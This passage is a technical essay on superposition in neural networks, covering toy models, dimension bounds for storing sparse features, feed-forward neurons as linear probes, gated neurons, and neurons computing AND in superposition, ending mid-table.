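The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x). If neither feature or only one is active, both readings are correct. If both are active, they cancel, and the decoder wrongly reports that neither is. This happens with probability p². Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), so the share of its variance that the decoder explains is

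R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

This is 89% for p = 0.1 and 99% for p = 0.01, and it approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

No linear decoder can explain more than 50% of either feature's variance with this code, however rare the features are. The best linear decoder for z₁ is x/2 + p. For small p, it outputs about ½ when only the first feature is active and about −½ when only the second is, so it is wrong by about ½ in both cases.

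The network could instead store one feature exactly and always guess the average of the other. That gives a total squared error of p(1 − p), compared with 2p² for the antipodal pair, so sharing the dimension gives less error whenever p is below ⅓, and about fifty times less at p = 0.01.

### When features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two features and one dimension while varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. They found abrupt transitions between leaving out the second feature, storing both in opposite directions as an antipodal pair, and using the dimension only for the second feature. Tom McGrath of DeepMind later solved a version of this case without biases and found that when the features are often active and both important, the network can also store them along the same direction, which makes them impossible to distinguish.

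*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a precise condition for when features share dimensions in a related model with a simpler, quadratic loss. Shi and colleagues summarize the condition in terms of excess kurtosis, the measure of extreme values introduced earlier. When excess kurtosis is above zero, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, while more important features get their own and less important ones get none. When it is below zero, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. A yes/no feature has an excess kurtosis of about 95 if it is active 1% of the time and −2 if it is active half the time.

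The amount of superposition depends on training as well as on the data. Liu and colleagues varied it in a similar toy model by changing weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With strong weight decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions. With weak or negative weight decay, it stored nearly all of the same 1,000 features.

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, they form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

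Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)²

The fraction of a dimension each feature gets is 1 for a feature that shares with no other and ½ for each member of an antipodal pair. The measured values fell near a few fractions, including ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. In a triangle, three vectors of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is active with the value 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. But if all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one in which none of them is active.

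Several groups reproduced the basic results, including researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI. Redwood found that the boundaries between the regimes look quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the regular shapes are at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model. They expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but are much less sure that the geometry will.

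Real features are also correlated, unlike these. In the toy model, features that tend to occur together get nearly perpendicular directions if there is room, and features that rarely occur together are more likely to get opposite directions. This reduces interference, because the features whose directions overlap most are seldom active at the same time. If the network has room for only one of two strongly correlated features, it stores their sum instead.

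### How many features fit?

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed to store m features when at most k are active at once and each has a value between −1 and 1. The number depends on the method used to read the features.

If any method of reading is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Given A and x, the decoder finds the list z′ with the smallest sum of absolute values such that Az′ = x. For suitable matrices A, that list is exactly z. The formula is plausible because the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k active features out of m is also roughly k log(m/k). But this decoder has to solve an optimization problem over all features together for every input.

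Linear accessibility is more demanding. If every feature must have a linear probe with an error below ε on every permitted input, then on the order of

k² log m

dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of

(k² / log k) log(m/k)

are necessary. The constants depend on ε, and the second result requires that m is large compared with k. The two expressions differ only by logarithmic factors, so linear reading needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of k. Adding a threshold to each probe does not change this rate.

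To prove that k² log m dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues use the coin-toss vectors from above as both representation and probe vectors. If no two vectors overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features together disturb a reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. Let δ be the probability that the coin tosses fail to produce such vectors. Solving the earlier formula for d gives

d = (2k² / ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

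For a million features, ten of them active, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, this is 800 × 28.3, or about 22,700 dimensions. An error below 0.5 is just small enough to tell a feature with the value 0 from one with the value 1. A failure probability of 0.5 is acceptable because it applies only to the random choice of vectors. If the first choice fails, one can draw new vectors, and once the vectors are good, the guarantee covers every input.

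| Features | Active at once | Dimensions, linear probes | k ln(m/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 22,700 | 115 |
| 1 million | 20 | 90,600 | 216 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 33,700 | 184 |

In this construction, doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of dimensions required, but multiplying the number of possible features by a thousand increases it by only about 50%. The last column shows how the requirement grows when decoding is unrestricted. It leaves out an unknown constant, so only the ratios between its rows are meaningful.

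The other proof shows that no choice of vectors does much better, even if the probe vectors differ from the representation vectors. Garg and colleagues consider the table of all products bᵢ · aⱼ, which records how strongly the probe for feature i responds to feature j. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Since all the vectors have d coordinates, the table has rank at most d, meaning that d of its rows determine all the others. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

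Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that there are enough such pairs that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other features. Its responses to at least k of those features have the same sign. When exactly k features from this same-sign group are active and no others are, the probe should output zero, but its output is off by more than ε.

Both results concern the worst case, in which all the interfering terms push a reading in the same direction. The terms usually don't all align, and Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that on the order of k log m dimensions are enough for a typical input. For the first row of the table, that is about 1,200 dimensions.

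A layer can hold exponentially many features only if k, the number active at once, stays fixed as the total number m grows. If each feature is instead active with a fixed probability p, k is about pm, so it grows with m. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to d, even with unrestricted decoding. For p = 0.001, the limit is about 145 features per dimension, up to a constant factor.

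Nearly perpendicular representation vectors are also not strictly necessary. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular vectors qᵢ of length 1 and two more such vectors, s and t, that are shared by all features. They then combine them in a way that, for one choice of numbers, gives

aᵢ = qᵢ + 3s and bᵢ = qᵢ + 3t

Any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only 0.1. Each probe still works almost as before, because s and t are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every qᵢ, which keeps bᵢ · aⱼ close to qᵢ · qⱼ. This construction requires long vectors. If all vectors have length 1 and the permitted error approaches zero, each feature's two vectors must coincide, and the vectors of different features must be perpendicular.

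### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer uses superposition to store more features than it has neurons, and each feature affects at least one neuron, some neuron must be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features. Researchers often treat polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition, but neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "French" along (0.71, 0.71) and "contract" along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular, so a probe along either one reads its feature without interference. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. No rotation can give three features their own axes in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which rotation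 doesn't change, and by whether a decoder can still recover the features. The definition also applies to the residual stream, which has no neurons.

Neurons can become polysemantic by chance, even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on this incidental polysemanticity. The random initial weights can place two features closest to the same neuron, and training with noise or with a penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. If each of 100 features ended up on a random one of 1,000 neurons, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron. This sharing saves no space, since most of the neurons remain unused.

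Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may respond to several concepts because they share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may simply detect the word "bank".

### Superposition in trained language models

The earliest evidence comes from word vectors. According to Shi and colleagues, Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under a simplified model of how text is generated, the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of vectors, one for each meaning. Arora's team recovered the separate meanings with sparse coding, a forerunner of today's sparse autoencoders.

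The clearest example in large language models is the output layer, which has to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models and found that they represent all of these tokens, not only the most frequent ones, and that the average squared overlap between token vectors falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. If each token counts as a feature, this is clearly superposition. But the average squared overlap between random vectors also falls as 1/d, so the result is not evidence that the models arrange token vectors especially efficiently. The measurement also covers only the output layer, not the residual stream in the middle of the network, where most of the features discussed so far were found.

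For the middle layers, the main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. Many of an autoencoder's directions correspond to something the model uses, but counting them doesn't tell us how many features the model has, because researchers choose the number of directions. With spare capacity, an autoencoder may learn more directions than the model has features, as in the earlier example of colours and shapes. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that the count is direct evidence of superposition, which is doubtful for this reason. It also infers that the directions must be nearly perpendicular, but a large set of directions could also consist of tight clusters.

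The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. I find it hard to believe that a few thousand perpendicular directions could hold everything such a model represents, but this is an argument from plausibility, and it assumes that the features are linear.

A direct test would need a list of more than d features, chosen in advance, and a decoder that recovers all of them from the same layer. Researchers know which features to look for in OthelloGPT, but it cannot provide this test because it has too few of them. Three possible states for each of 64 squares make at most 192 directions, which would fit into its 512 dimensions without any overlap.

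## What does a feed-forward neuron do as a linear probe?

A feed-forward neuron computes g(w · x + c) from the activation vector x, its input weights w and its bias c. If the residual stream stores features as a sum of directions, we can work out what each feature contributes to this number.

### Signal, interference and bias

Choose one feature, say feature 1, as the target and substitute x = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ:

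w · x + c = z₁(w · a₁) + [z₂(w · a₂) + … + zₘ(w · aₘ)] + c

The first term is the signal, and the terms in brackets are the interference. The product w · aⱼ determines how strongly the neuron responds to feature j. The feature raises the reading if this product is positive and lowers it if negative. Shi and colleagues split the output of a linear decoder in the same way, but add a term, w · r, for any part r of the activations that is not a sum of features.

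Whether a feature counts as interference depends on which feature we choose as the target. If w · a is 0.7 for both French and contracts, contracts interfere when the target is French and vice versa, but the neuron computes the same number in both cases.

The points where w · x + c = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3). It is perpendicular to w and lies |c|/‖w‖ from the origin. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane and ‖w‖ times x's distance from it on the other. The threshold therefore removes interference only from readings that stay below it. If a reading exceeds the threshold, all of its interference reaches the output.

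A neuron's activation has no fixed unit. If we double w and c and halve the output weights v, a ReLU neuron adds the same vector to the stream, but its activation is twice as large. An activation of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to other activations of the same neuron.

### A neuron reading a pentagon

The toy model with five features in two dimensions is small enough to check every case. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the representation vectors have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The target's vector a₁ has a dot product of 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the two distant vectors. The neuron is a ReLU with w = a₁ and a bias of −0.309, which is just enough to cancel the input from one active neighbour.

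| Active features | w · x | w · x + c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.309 | 0 |
| Target | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| One neighbour | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| Both neighbours | 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.309 (false alarm) |
| Target and one neighbour | 1.309 | 1 | 1 |
| Target and one distant feature | 0.191 | −0.118 | 0 (miss) |

The false alarm and the miss have the same cause. The vectors of the target's two neighbours add up to 0.618a₁, so a text with both neighbours looks like a text with a weaker version of the target. The target's neuron becomes active, and the neurons for the two neighbours stay inactive. If feature values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no decoder can distinguish both neighbours at full strength from the target at 62% strength.

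How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present in 5% of texts, independently of the others. Among 10,000 texts, 500 contain the target. The neuron misses it in about 44 of those and gives about 21 false alarms in the other 9,500. Without the bias, it would miss the target in only one text, but a single neighbour would be enough to activate it, causing about 836 false alarms.

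The bias also reduces the reading of the target from 1 to 0.691. Larger output weights can make up for this, but they also amplify any interference that exceeds the threshold. The toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained learned a slight negative bias and vector lengths that compensated for it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that a negative bias suppresses spurious activations only as long as total interference stays within a limit. In the pentagon, interference from two neighbours already exceeds that limit. Someone who can alter the input could deliberately combine many small overlaps that all push a reading in the same direction.

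### A neuron reading 4,096 dimensions

Now let the representation vectors be random directions of length 1 in d = 4,096 dimensions, and let w = a₁ again. The typical overlap w · aⱼ is then 1/√d = 1/64, as before. If n other features are active with the value 1, their contributions add up like the steps of a random walk, so the interference has a standard deviation of

√(n/d)

The standard deviation of the interference is 0.11 with 49 other features and 0.31 with 399. A bias of −0.5 sets the threshold at 0.5, halfway between the average readings without the target (0) and with it (1). If the interference is roughly normally distributed, it exceeds 0.5 in 2.4 cases per million with 49 other features and in 5.5% of cases with 399.

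Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem if the target feature is rare. If a model has a million features and 50 are active at each token position, the average feature is active at 50 out of a million positions. If 400 are active at each position, the average rises to 400 out of a million.

| | 49 others active | 399 others active |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of interference | 0.11 | 0.31 |
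| Positions with the target, per million | 50 | 400 |
| Detected | 50 | 378 |
| False alarms, per million | 2.4 | 55,000 |

About 95% of the neuron's activations are correct when 49 other directions are active, but fewer than 1% are correct when 399 are. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would still leave about 5,200 false alarms and reduce correct detections to 296. The sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 directions on an average token, which is between these two cases. However, real feature values vary, and real directions are not random.

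The Alignment Forum post *some costs of superposition* also adds up interference as a random walk, but assumes a much larger overlap between two features, √(8 ln m / d). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this overlap is 0.16 instead of 0.016, and interference from 49 other features would drown out the signal. A commenter objected that the typical overlap of random directions has no logarithmic factor, and the author conceded that the larger figure describes a worst case.

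The post also argues that superposition makes a probe's readings more like yes/no answers. The number of levels a probe can distinguish is at most the largest feature value divided by the noise. In the example, this is about nine with 49 other features and three with 399, so a neuron that detects French reliably may still be poor at measuring how French a text is.

Unlike ordinary noise, interference produces the same error whenever the same set of features is active. If certain legal terms together activate a French neuron, they will do so in every contract that contains them. Overlap can also be useful. If French texts often mention Paris, a positive overlap between the French and Paris features strengthens the reading of each when it is likely to be right. Whether networks mostly filter out interference or use it constructively is an open question, according to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage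 Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025).

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) measures how well a neuron isolates a feature by dividing the variance that the feature contributes to the neuron's activation by the variance from all other sources. This ratio would be misleading if we applied it to w · x, before the threshold. In the example with 50 active features, the target contributes only about 0.4% as much variance as the interference, because it is nearly always absent. Yet applying a threshold to w · x produces a detector for which the target is present 95% of the time the detector is active.

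### The best direction for reading a feature

Both examples set w equal to the target's representation vector, which is often not the best choice. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a classical formula for the probe vector that responds to its own feature with strength 1 and has the smallest sum of squared responses to all the others. With

S = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + … + aₘaₘᵀ and hᵢ = aᵢ · S⁻¹aᵢ

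the best probe vector is bᵢ = S⁻¹aᵢ / hᵢ, and the sum of squared responses to the other features is 1/hᵢ − 1.

For example, suppose French is again (1, 0) and contracts is (0.6, 0.8), and we add a feature for music along (0, 1). The formula gives (1, −0.29) as the probe vector for French. The table compares this vector with French's representation vector and with the vector perpendicular to contracts.

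| Probe vector for French | Response to contracts | Response to music | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| (1, −0.75) | 0 | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| (1, −0.29) | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.22 |

The formula treats all features as equally common. If contracts were a hundred times more common than music, weighting the squares by frequency would give (1, −0.74), and a neuron with those weights would barely respond to contracts. So even if two models stored all their features along the same directions, their neurons might need different weights to read French well if the models process different texts.

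Borobia and colleagues also tested how close real sets of directions come to the lowest possible interference. For 40 published matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders, the average squared interference under the best probe vectors was between 0.6% and 20% above the theoretical minimum. Random directions almost reached that minimum, so they approximate the average interference of real directions reasonably well, but not the rate of rare errors. In the example with 49 other features, 20% more squared interference would raise the standard deviation by only 10%, but it would raise the false-alarm rate from 2.4 to about 15 in a million.

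A lower average error does not always mean that a probe separates texts better. Shi and colleagues show that for evenly spread vectors such as the pentagon, the best linear decoder reduces squared error by a factor of m/d compared with reading each feature along its own vector, provided the feature values vary equally and independently around zero. For the pentagon, this factor is 2.5, but the decoder achieves it by multiplying every reading by 0.4, which shrinks signal and interference equally. This scaling doesn't help a neuron, since its threshold and output weights can be rescaled to match.

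Garg and colleagues ask how far apart a feature's probe vector b and representation vector a can be. To read the feature with an error below ε, b · a must be at least about 1 − ε, so the cosine of the angle between them is at least

(1 − ε) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If both vectors have a length of at most 1 and ε is 0.1, the cosine is at least 0.9, so the angle between them is at most 26 degrees. If both can be as long as 3, the cosine can be as low as 0.1. A drawback of long probe vectors is that they also amplify whatever the feature sum leaves out.

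These results also settle which weights of a sparse autoencoder contain a feature's "true" direction. The encoder weights that detect a feature can differ from the decoder weights that write it. Garg and colleagues argue that this is expected, because the encoder weights estimate a probe vector and the decoder weights estimate a representation vector. A neuron can likewise respond to French even if its input weights have a small cosine with the representation vector of French.

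### Reading a point on a circle

When a feature occupies a circle instead of a line, a neuron responds to one arc of it. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and w has length 1 and points towards Wednesday. The reading is the cosine of the angle between the day and Wednesday, which is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, −0.22 for Monday and Friday, and −0.90 for the weekend.

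The bias c determines the width of the arc that activates the neuron. With c = −0.7, only Wednesday activates it. With c = −0.5, Tuesday and Thursday also activate it, but their output is 0.12, compared with 0.5 for Wednesday. With c = 0.3, the neuron is active from Monday to Friday. The drawback of a positive bias is that the neuron is also active when the text mentions no day. The reading is then 0, so with c = 0.3 the neuron outputs 0.3, more than it does for Monday.

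The width also depends on how strongly the model represents the day. If the radius doubles, the readings for Tuesday and Thursday rise to 1.25, above the threshold of 0.7, so the neuron that responded only to Wednesday now responds to those days too. A researcher's name for the neuron would depend on which texts they looked at, and they couldn't tell from its output that the days form a circle.

### How much does the nonlinearity help?

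The toy model of Elhage and colleagues stores more features than it has dimensions only if it has a ReLU. This seems to contradict a proof by Garg and colleagues that giving each probe a bias and an activation function hardly increases the number of features a layer can store.

The theorem is about yes/no features and requires each reading to exceed its threshold exactly when the feature is present, for every combination of at most k active features. For k below √m, the lower bound on the number of dimensions is the same as for linear probes without a threshold, up to a constant factor. An increasing activation function cannot help, because if a text without the target has a higher reading than a text with it, the output for the first text is still at least as high as for the second. GELU doesn't help either when the test is whether the output is positive, since its output is positive exactly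 when its input is.

The pentagon fails this test for k = 2, whatever the neuron's weights and threshold. Adding the target to each of the two distant features gives two vectors whose average is 0.191a₁. To detect the target, w · x must be above the threshold for both vectors, and therefore at their average. But 0.191a₁ lies between 0, the vector for the empty text, and 0.618a₁, the vector for the text with both neighbours. Neither text contains the target, so w · x must be below the threshold at both, and therefore also at 0.191a₁, which is a contradiction.

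Training the toy model minimizes the average squared error, so a failure on a rare combination costs little. If each of the five features is present in 5% of texts, we can calculate how much of the target's variance different decoders explain:

| Decoder for the target | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Best linear decoder | 40% |
| ReLU along a₁, no bias | 75% |
| ReLU along a₁, bias −0.309, output rescaled | 87% |

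The ReLU helps this much because most texts contain at most one feature, and in those it removes most of the interference.

Both results are therefore correct. The theorem concerns guarantees for every permitted text and describes how the required number of dimensions grows, so it leaves out constant factors that can matter in a small network. Language models are trained to reduce an average loss, so the toy model's criterion is closer to what training optimizes. But someone looking for the worst possible input needs the guarantee.

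### Gated neurons

A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, p and q, and computes

h = Swish(p · x) × (q · x)

where Swish(u) = u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) is another smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds hv to the stream. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), this design, called SwiGLU, is standard in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

For large positive values of p · x, Swish(p · x) is close to p · x, and the output is roughly the product of two probe readings. Substituting the feature sum gives one term for every pair of features:

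h ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ (p · aᵢ)(q · aⱼ)

If p detects French and q detects contracts, the neuron responds most strongly to contracts written in French. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) describes this condition as two signals that must occur together. Until training aligns both sets of weights with a feature, multiplying the two signals weakens that feature's effect.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the sign of the output also carries information. If p · x = 3 and q · x = 2, the output is 5.7. If q · x is −2, the output is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output weights from the stream, whereas an ordinary ReLU neuron can only add them. When p · x is slightly negative, Swish(p · x) is negative too, so the output has the opposite sign from q · x. For p · x = −1 and q · x = 2, the output is −0.54. For p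 · x = −5 and the same q · x, it is only −0.07, so the gate is almost closed.

We can multiply q by any nonzero number and divide v by the same number without changing what the neuron adds to the stream. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses this symmetry to show that the size of a gradient can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The number can also be −1, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is meaningful only in combination with v. We can't rescale p in the same way, because Swish's output doesn't scale in proportion to its input.

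Multiplying two readings can partly replace a bias, which many gated models lack. Suppose both readings are 1 when the target is present and about 0.11 when there is only interference. With a ReLU as the gate, the neuron outputs 1 for the target and about 0.012 for interference. A single ReLU without a bias would output 1 and 0.11, so multiplying makes the output from interference about nine times smaller.

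This works best if p and q pick up different interference, because a large false output then requires errors in both readings. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two sets of input weights are almost perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. The protection against false outputs disappears when one reading is correct. For example, if the gate correctly detects French but the text is not a contract, any interference in q · x passes through to the output.

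The threshold theorem does not cover gated neurons, because a product of two probes is not an increasing function of one reading. With a ReLU gate, the output is positive in a wedge between two hyperplanes rather than everywhere on one side of a single hyperplane.

### What normalization does to the threshold

So far, we have treated x as a plain sum of features, but a neuron receives the stream s only after RMSNorm rescales it to length √d. If features have strength 1 in a 4,096-dimensional stream, the target's contribution therefore depends on how many other features are active, even if their directions are all perpendicular to w.

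With 49 other features, s has a length of about √50, and the target contributes 64/√50, or about 9, to the reading. With 399 others, the length is about 20 and the contribution only 3.2. The interference has a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases, so a threshold of 4.5, half the signal in the first case, gives about 3 false alarms per million readings either way. With normalization, the extra features cause misses instead of false alarms, and the neuron misses the target about 91% of the time when there are 399 others.

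The hyperplane picture changes as well. Since the normalized vector always has length √d, the condition w · x > −c is equivalent to

cos(w, s) > −c / (‖w‖√d)

where cos(w, s) is the cosine of the angle between w and the stream. In the stream before normalization, a neuron with a negative bias is therefore active inside a cone around w, not on one side of a flat surface. Doubling the whole stream changes nothing, but doubling only the target brings s closer to w. Without a bias, the cone widens to a half-space, and the sign of the reading does not depend on normalization at all.

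### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) developed the comparison of a feed-forward layer to a lookup memory, with input weights as keys and output weights as values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this description and writes out the biases.

The memory account and the probe account start from the same formula but differ on what a key is likely to match. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures one or more patterns in the text, and that its value represents which tokens tend to follow. They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for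 patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television programmes. The patterns covered 65 to 80% of the passages, and in the upper layers they were more often about meaning than about particular words.

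It is less surprising that a neuron responds to several patterns if we think of it as a probe. Any combination of features that pushes w · x past the threshold activates the neuron, so quite different texts can activate it. The word "key" suggests a match with one stored item, but in a weighted sum, several partial matches can also replace a full one, as the two neighbours do in the pentagon.

The values only partly fit the memory account. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's stored token vectors to find which token the neuron promotes most, then compared it with the token that actually followed the passage that activated the neuron most. The two tokens matched in up to 3.5% of cases in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but almost never in the first ten layers, which may not write in terms of output tokens at all.

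A feed-forward layer combines the outputs of many neurons rather than looking up one entry at a time. In the classical neural memory, a softmax normalizes the keys' weights, so a strong match for one key reduces the weight of the others. ReLU activations are not normalized in this way. In a sample of 4,000 passages, 10 to 50% of a layer's neurons (roughly 400 to 2,000) were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron.

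### How a neuron differs from a trained probe

The comparison with a probe describes what a neuron computes, but not how it came to compute it. To train a probe for French, a researcher supplies a label y for every text, 1 for French and 0 otherwise. If the probe predicts a probability ŷ, each training step changes its vector b by a small multiple of

(y − ŷ) x

A neuron has no labels. Let δ be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the stream after the layer, which is the direction of change that would increase the loss fastest. Gradient descent then changes the neuron's input weights w by a small multiple of

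−(v · δ) g′(w · x + c) x

where g′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. In place of the error y − ŷ stands −(v · δ), which is positive if adding more of v would have improved the prediction. It depends on the neuron's own output weights, on everything the later layers do and on what the other neurons have already added. For a ReLU, g′ is zero below the threshold, so texts that leave the neuron inactive do not change its input weights. A probe for French, by contrast, learns from English texts as well as French ones.

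This rule does not assign one feature to each neuron, and there would usually be too few neurons to do so. A layer with d = 4,096 typically has 16,384 neurons, so if the stream held a million features, it would have about 61 for every neuron. Garg and colleagues note that a layer contains only as many linear probes as it has neurons, and infer that layers must do more than extract individual features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly distinguishes neurons, which are parts of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about what the model represents.

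Researchers usually turn a probe's reading into a yes or no, which hides small errors, but a neuron passes the whole amount above its threshold on to the rest of the model. In the pentagon, the neuron outputs 0.691 for the target alone and 1 for the target with one neighbour. A yes/no probe would be correct both times, but the neuron adds 45% more of v in the second case.

Other neurons can correct such errors, because the training loss depends only on the neurons' combined effect on the prediction. If one neuron adds too much of v whenever two features occur together, a second neuron that responds to the same pair can subtract the excess. A researcher who tests the two neurons separately might see both as inaccurate probes for every feature they could name.

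## Can neurons compute new features in superposition?

If a model stores "Michael" and "Jordan" as two directions, a linear probe can detect either name, but it can't compute the feature "Michael Jordan" from them. If the probe outputs 0 when neither name is present and 0 when only one is, it also outputs 0 when both are, so computing such a feature requires a nonlinearity. A layer can compute more of these features than it has neurons, and researchers call this computation in superposition.

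### One neuron computing AND

Let b₁ and b₂ be probe vectors that read the values z₁ of "Michael" and z₂ of "Jordan". A ReLU neuron with input weights b₁ + b₂ and a bias of −1 computes

ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1)

which is 1 if both names are present and 0 otherwise. This is the logical operation AND. A gated neuron can compute it by multiplication, since z₁z₂ is also 1 only if both values are 1.

If the two readings contain interference e₁ and e₂, the neuron computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1 + e₁ + e₂). When only "Michael" is present, this equals ReLU(e₁ + e₂), so even slight positive interference causes a false output. A bias of −1.5 leaves a margin of 0.5 on both sides, and doubling the output weights makes up for the smaller activation.

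The neuron adds up the interference from two readings, so the margin protects it less than it would a neuron that reads a single feature. With the previous section's random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 49 other features active, the standard deviation of the interference rises from 0.11 to 0.15, and the interference exceeds 0.5 in roughly 600 cases per million, up from 2.4. Texts that contain only one of the names are also much more common than texts about Michael Jordan, so the neuron has many chances to fire wrongly.

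### Absolute values

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues from 2022 mostly had to store features and recover them. In one further experiment, the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, with values between −1 and 1. Two neurons can do this exactly:

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)

A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 neurons on 100 features of decreasing importance. When the features were often active, each neuron represented one feature. When they were rarely active, neurons represented several features each, and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

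They also traced how one network limits the errors that sharing causes. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(z₁ − z₂) and adds its output to both results, to cover positive z₁ and negative z₂. If only z₁ is active, with the value 1, the second result is wrongly 1. If only z₂ is active, with the value −1, the first result is wrongly 1. The trained network used unequal weights instead, as in

ReLU(2z₁ − ½z₂)

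and added half of this output to the first result and twice this output to the second. Now z₂ = −1 alone gives the correct second result and an error of only ¼ in the first. But z₁ = 1 alone gives an error of 4 in the second result. Another neuron cancels this error by subtracting a large amount from the second result whenever z₁ is positive, and a final ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The arrangement works as long as the two features are rarely active together. If both are 1, for example, the subtraction also wipes out the correct second result.

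### Many ANDs from few neurons

Neurons can jointly detect names in a similar way. The post *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a network that recognizes eight athletes with six neurons. Each athlete is assigned a different set of three neurons, and each neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 for each first and last name of its four athletes. "Peyton Manning" activates all three of his neurons, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two that Peyton Manning shares with Babe Ruth. A threshold of 2.5 on the sum of the outputs therefore separates real athletes from mixed-up names, although individual neurons respond to both. The same design recognizes 64 athletes with 12 neurons.

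*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to every possible pair of inputs. With m = 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. The paper's construction needs far fewer neurons if only a few inputs are active at once.

It starts by connecting each of n neurons to a random subset of the inputs. Each connection exists with probability p and has a weight of 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron is active whenever at least two of its inputs are. To read the AND of "Michael" and "Jordan", one averages the outputs of the roughly p²n neurons connected to both. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.05, each neuron has about 50 inputs, and each pair of inputs shares about 25 neurons.

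If both names are present, all 25 neurons output at least 1. If only "Michael" is present, a neuron in this group is active only if it is also connected to another active input. With two other inputs active, this is true of about one neuron in ten. These neurons are active when they shouldn't be, but which neurons they are depends on the other inputs, and averaging over the group reduces the effect of their errors. The table gives the expected average when three inputs are active.

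| Active inputs | Reading for "Michael Jordan" |
|---|---|
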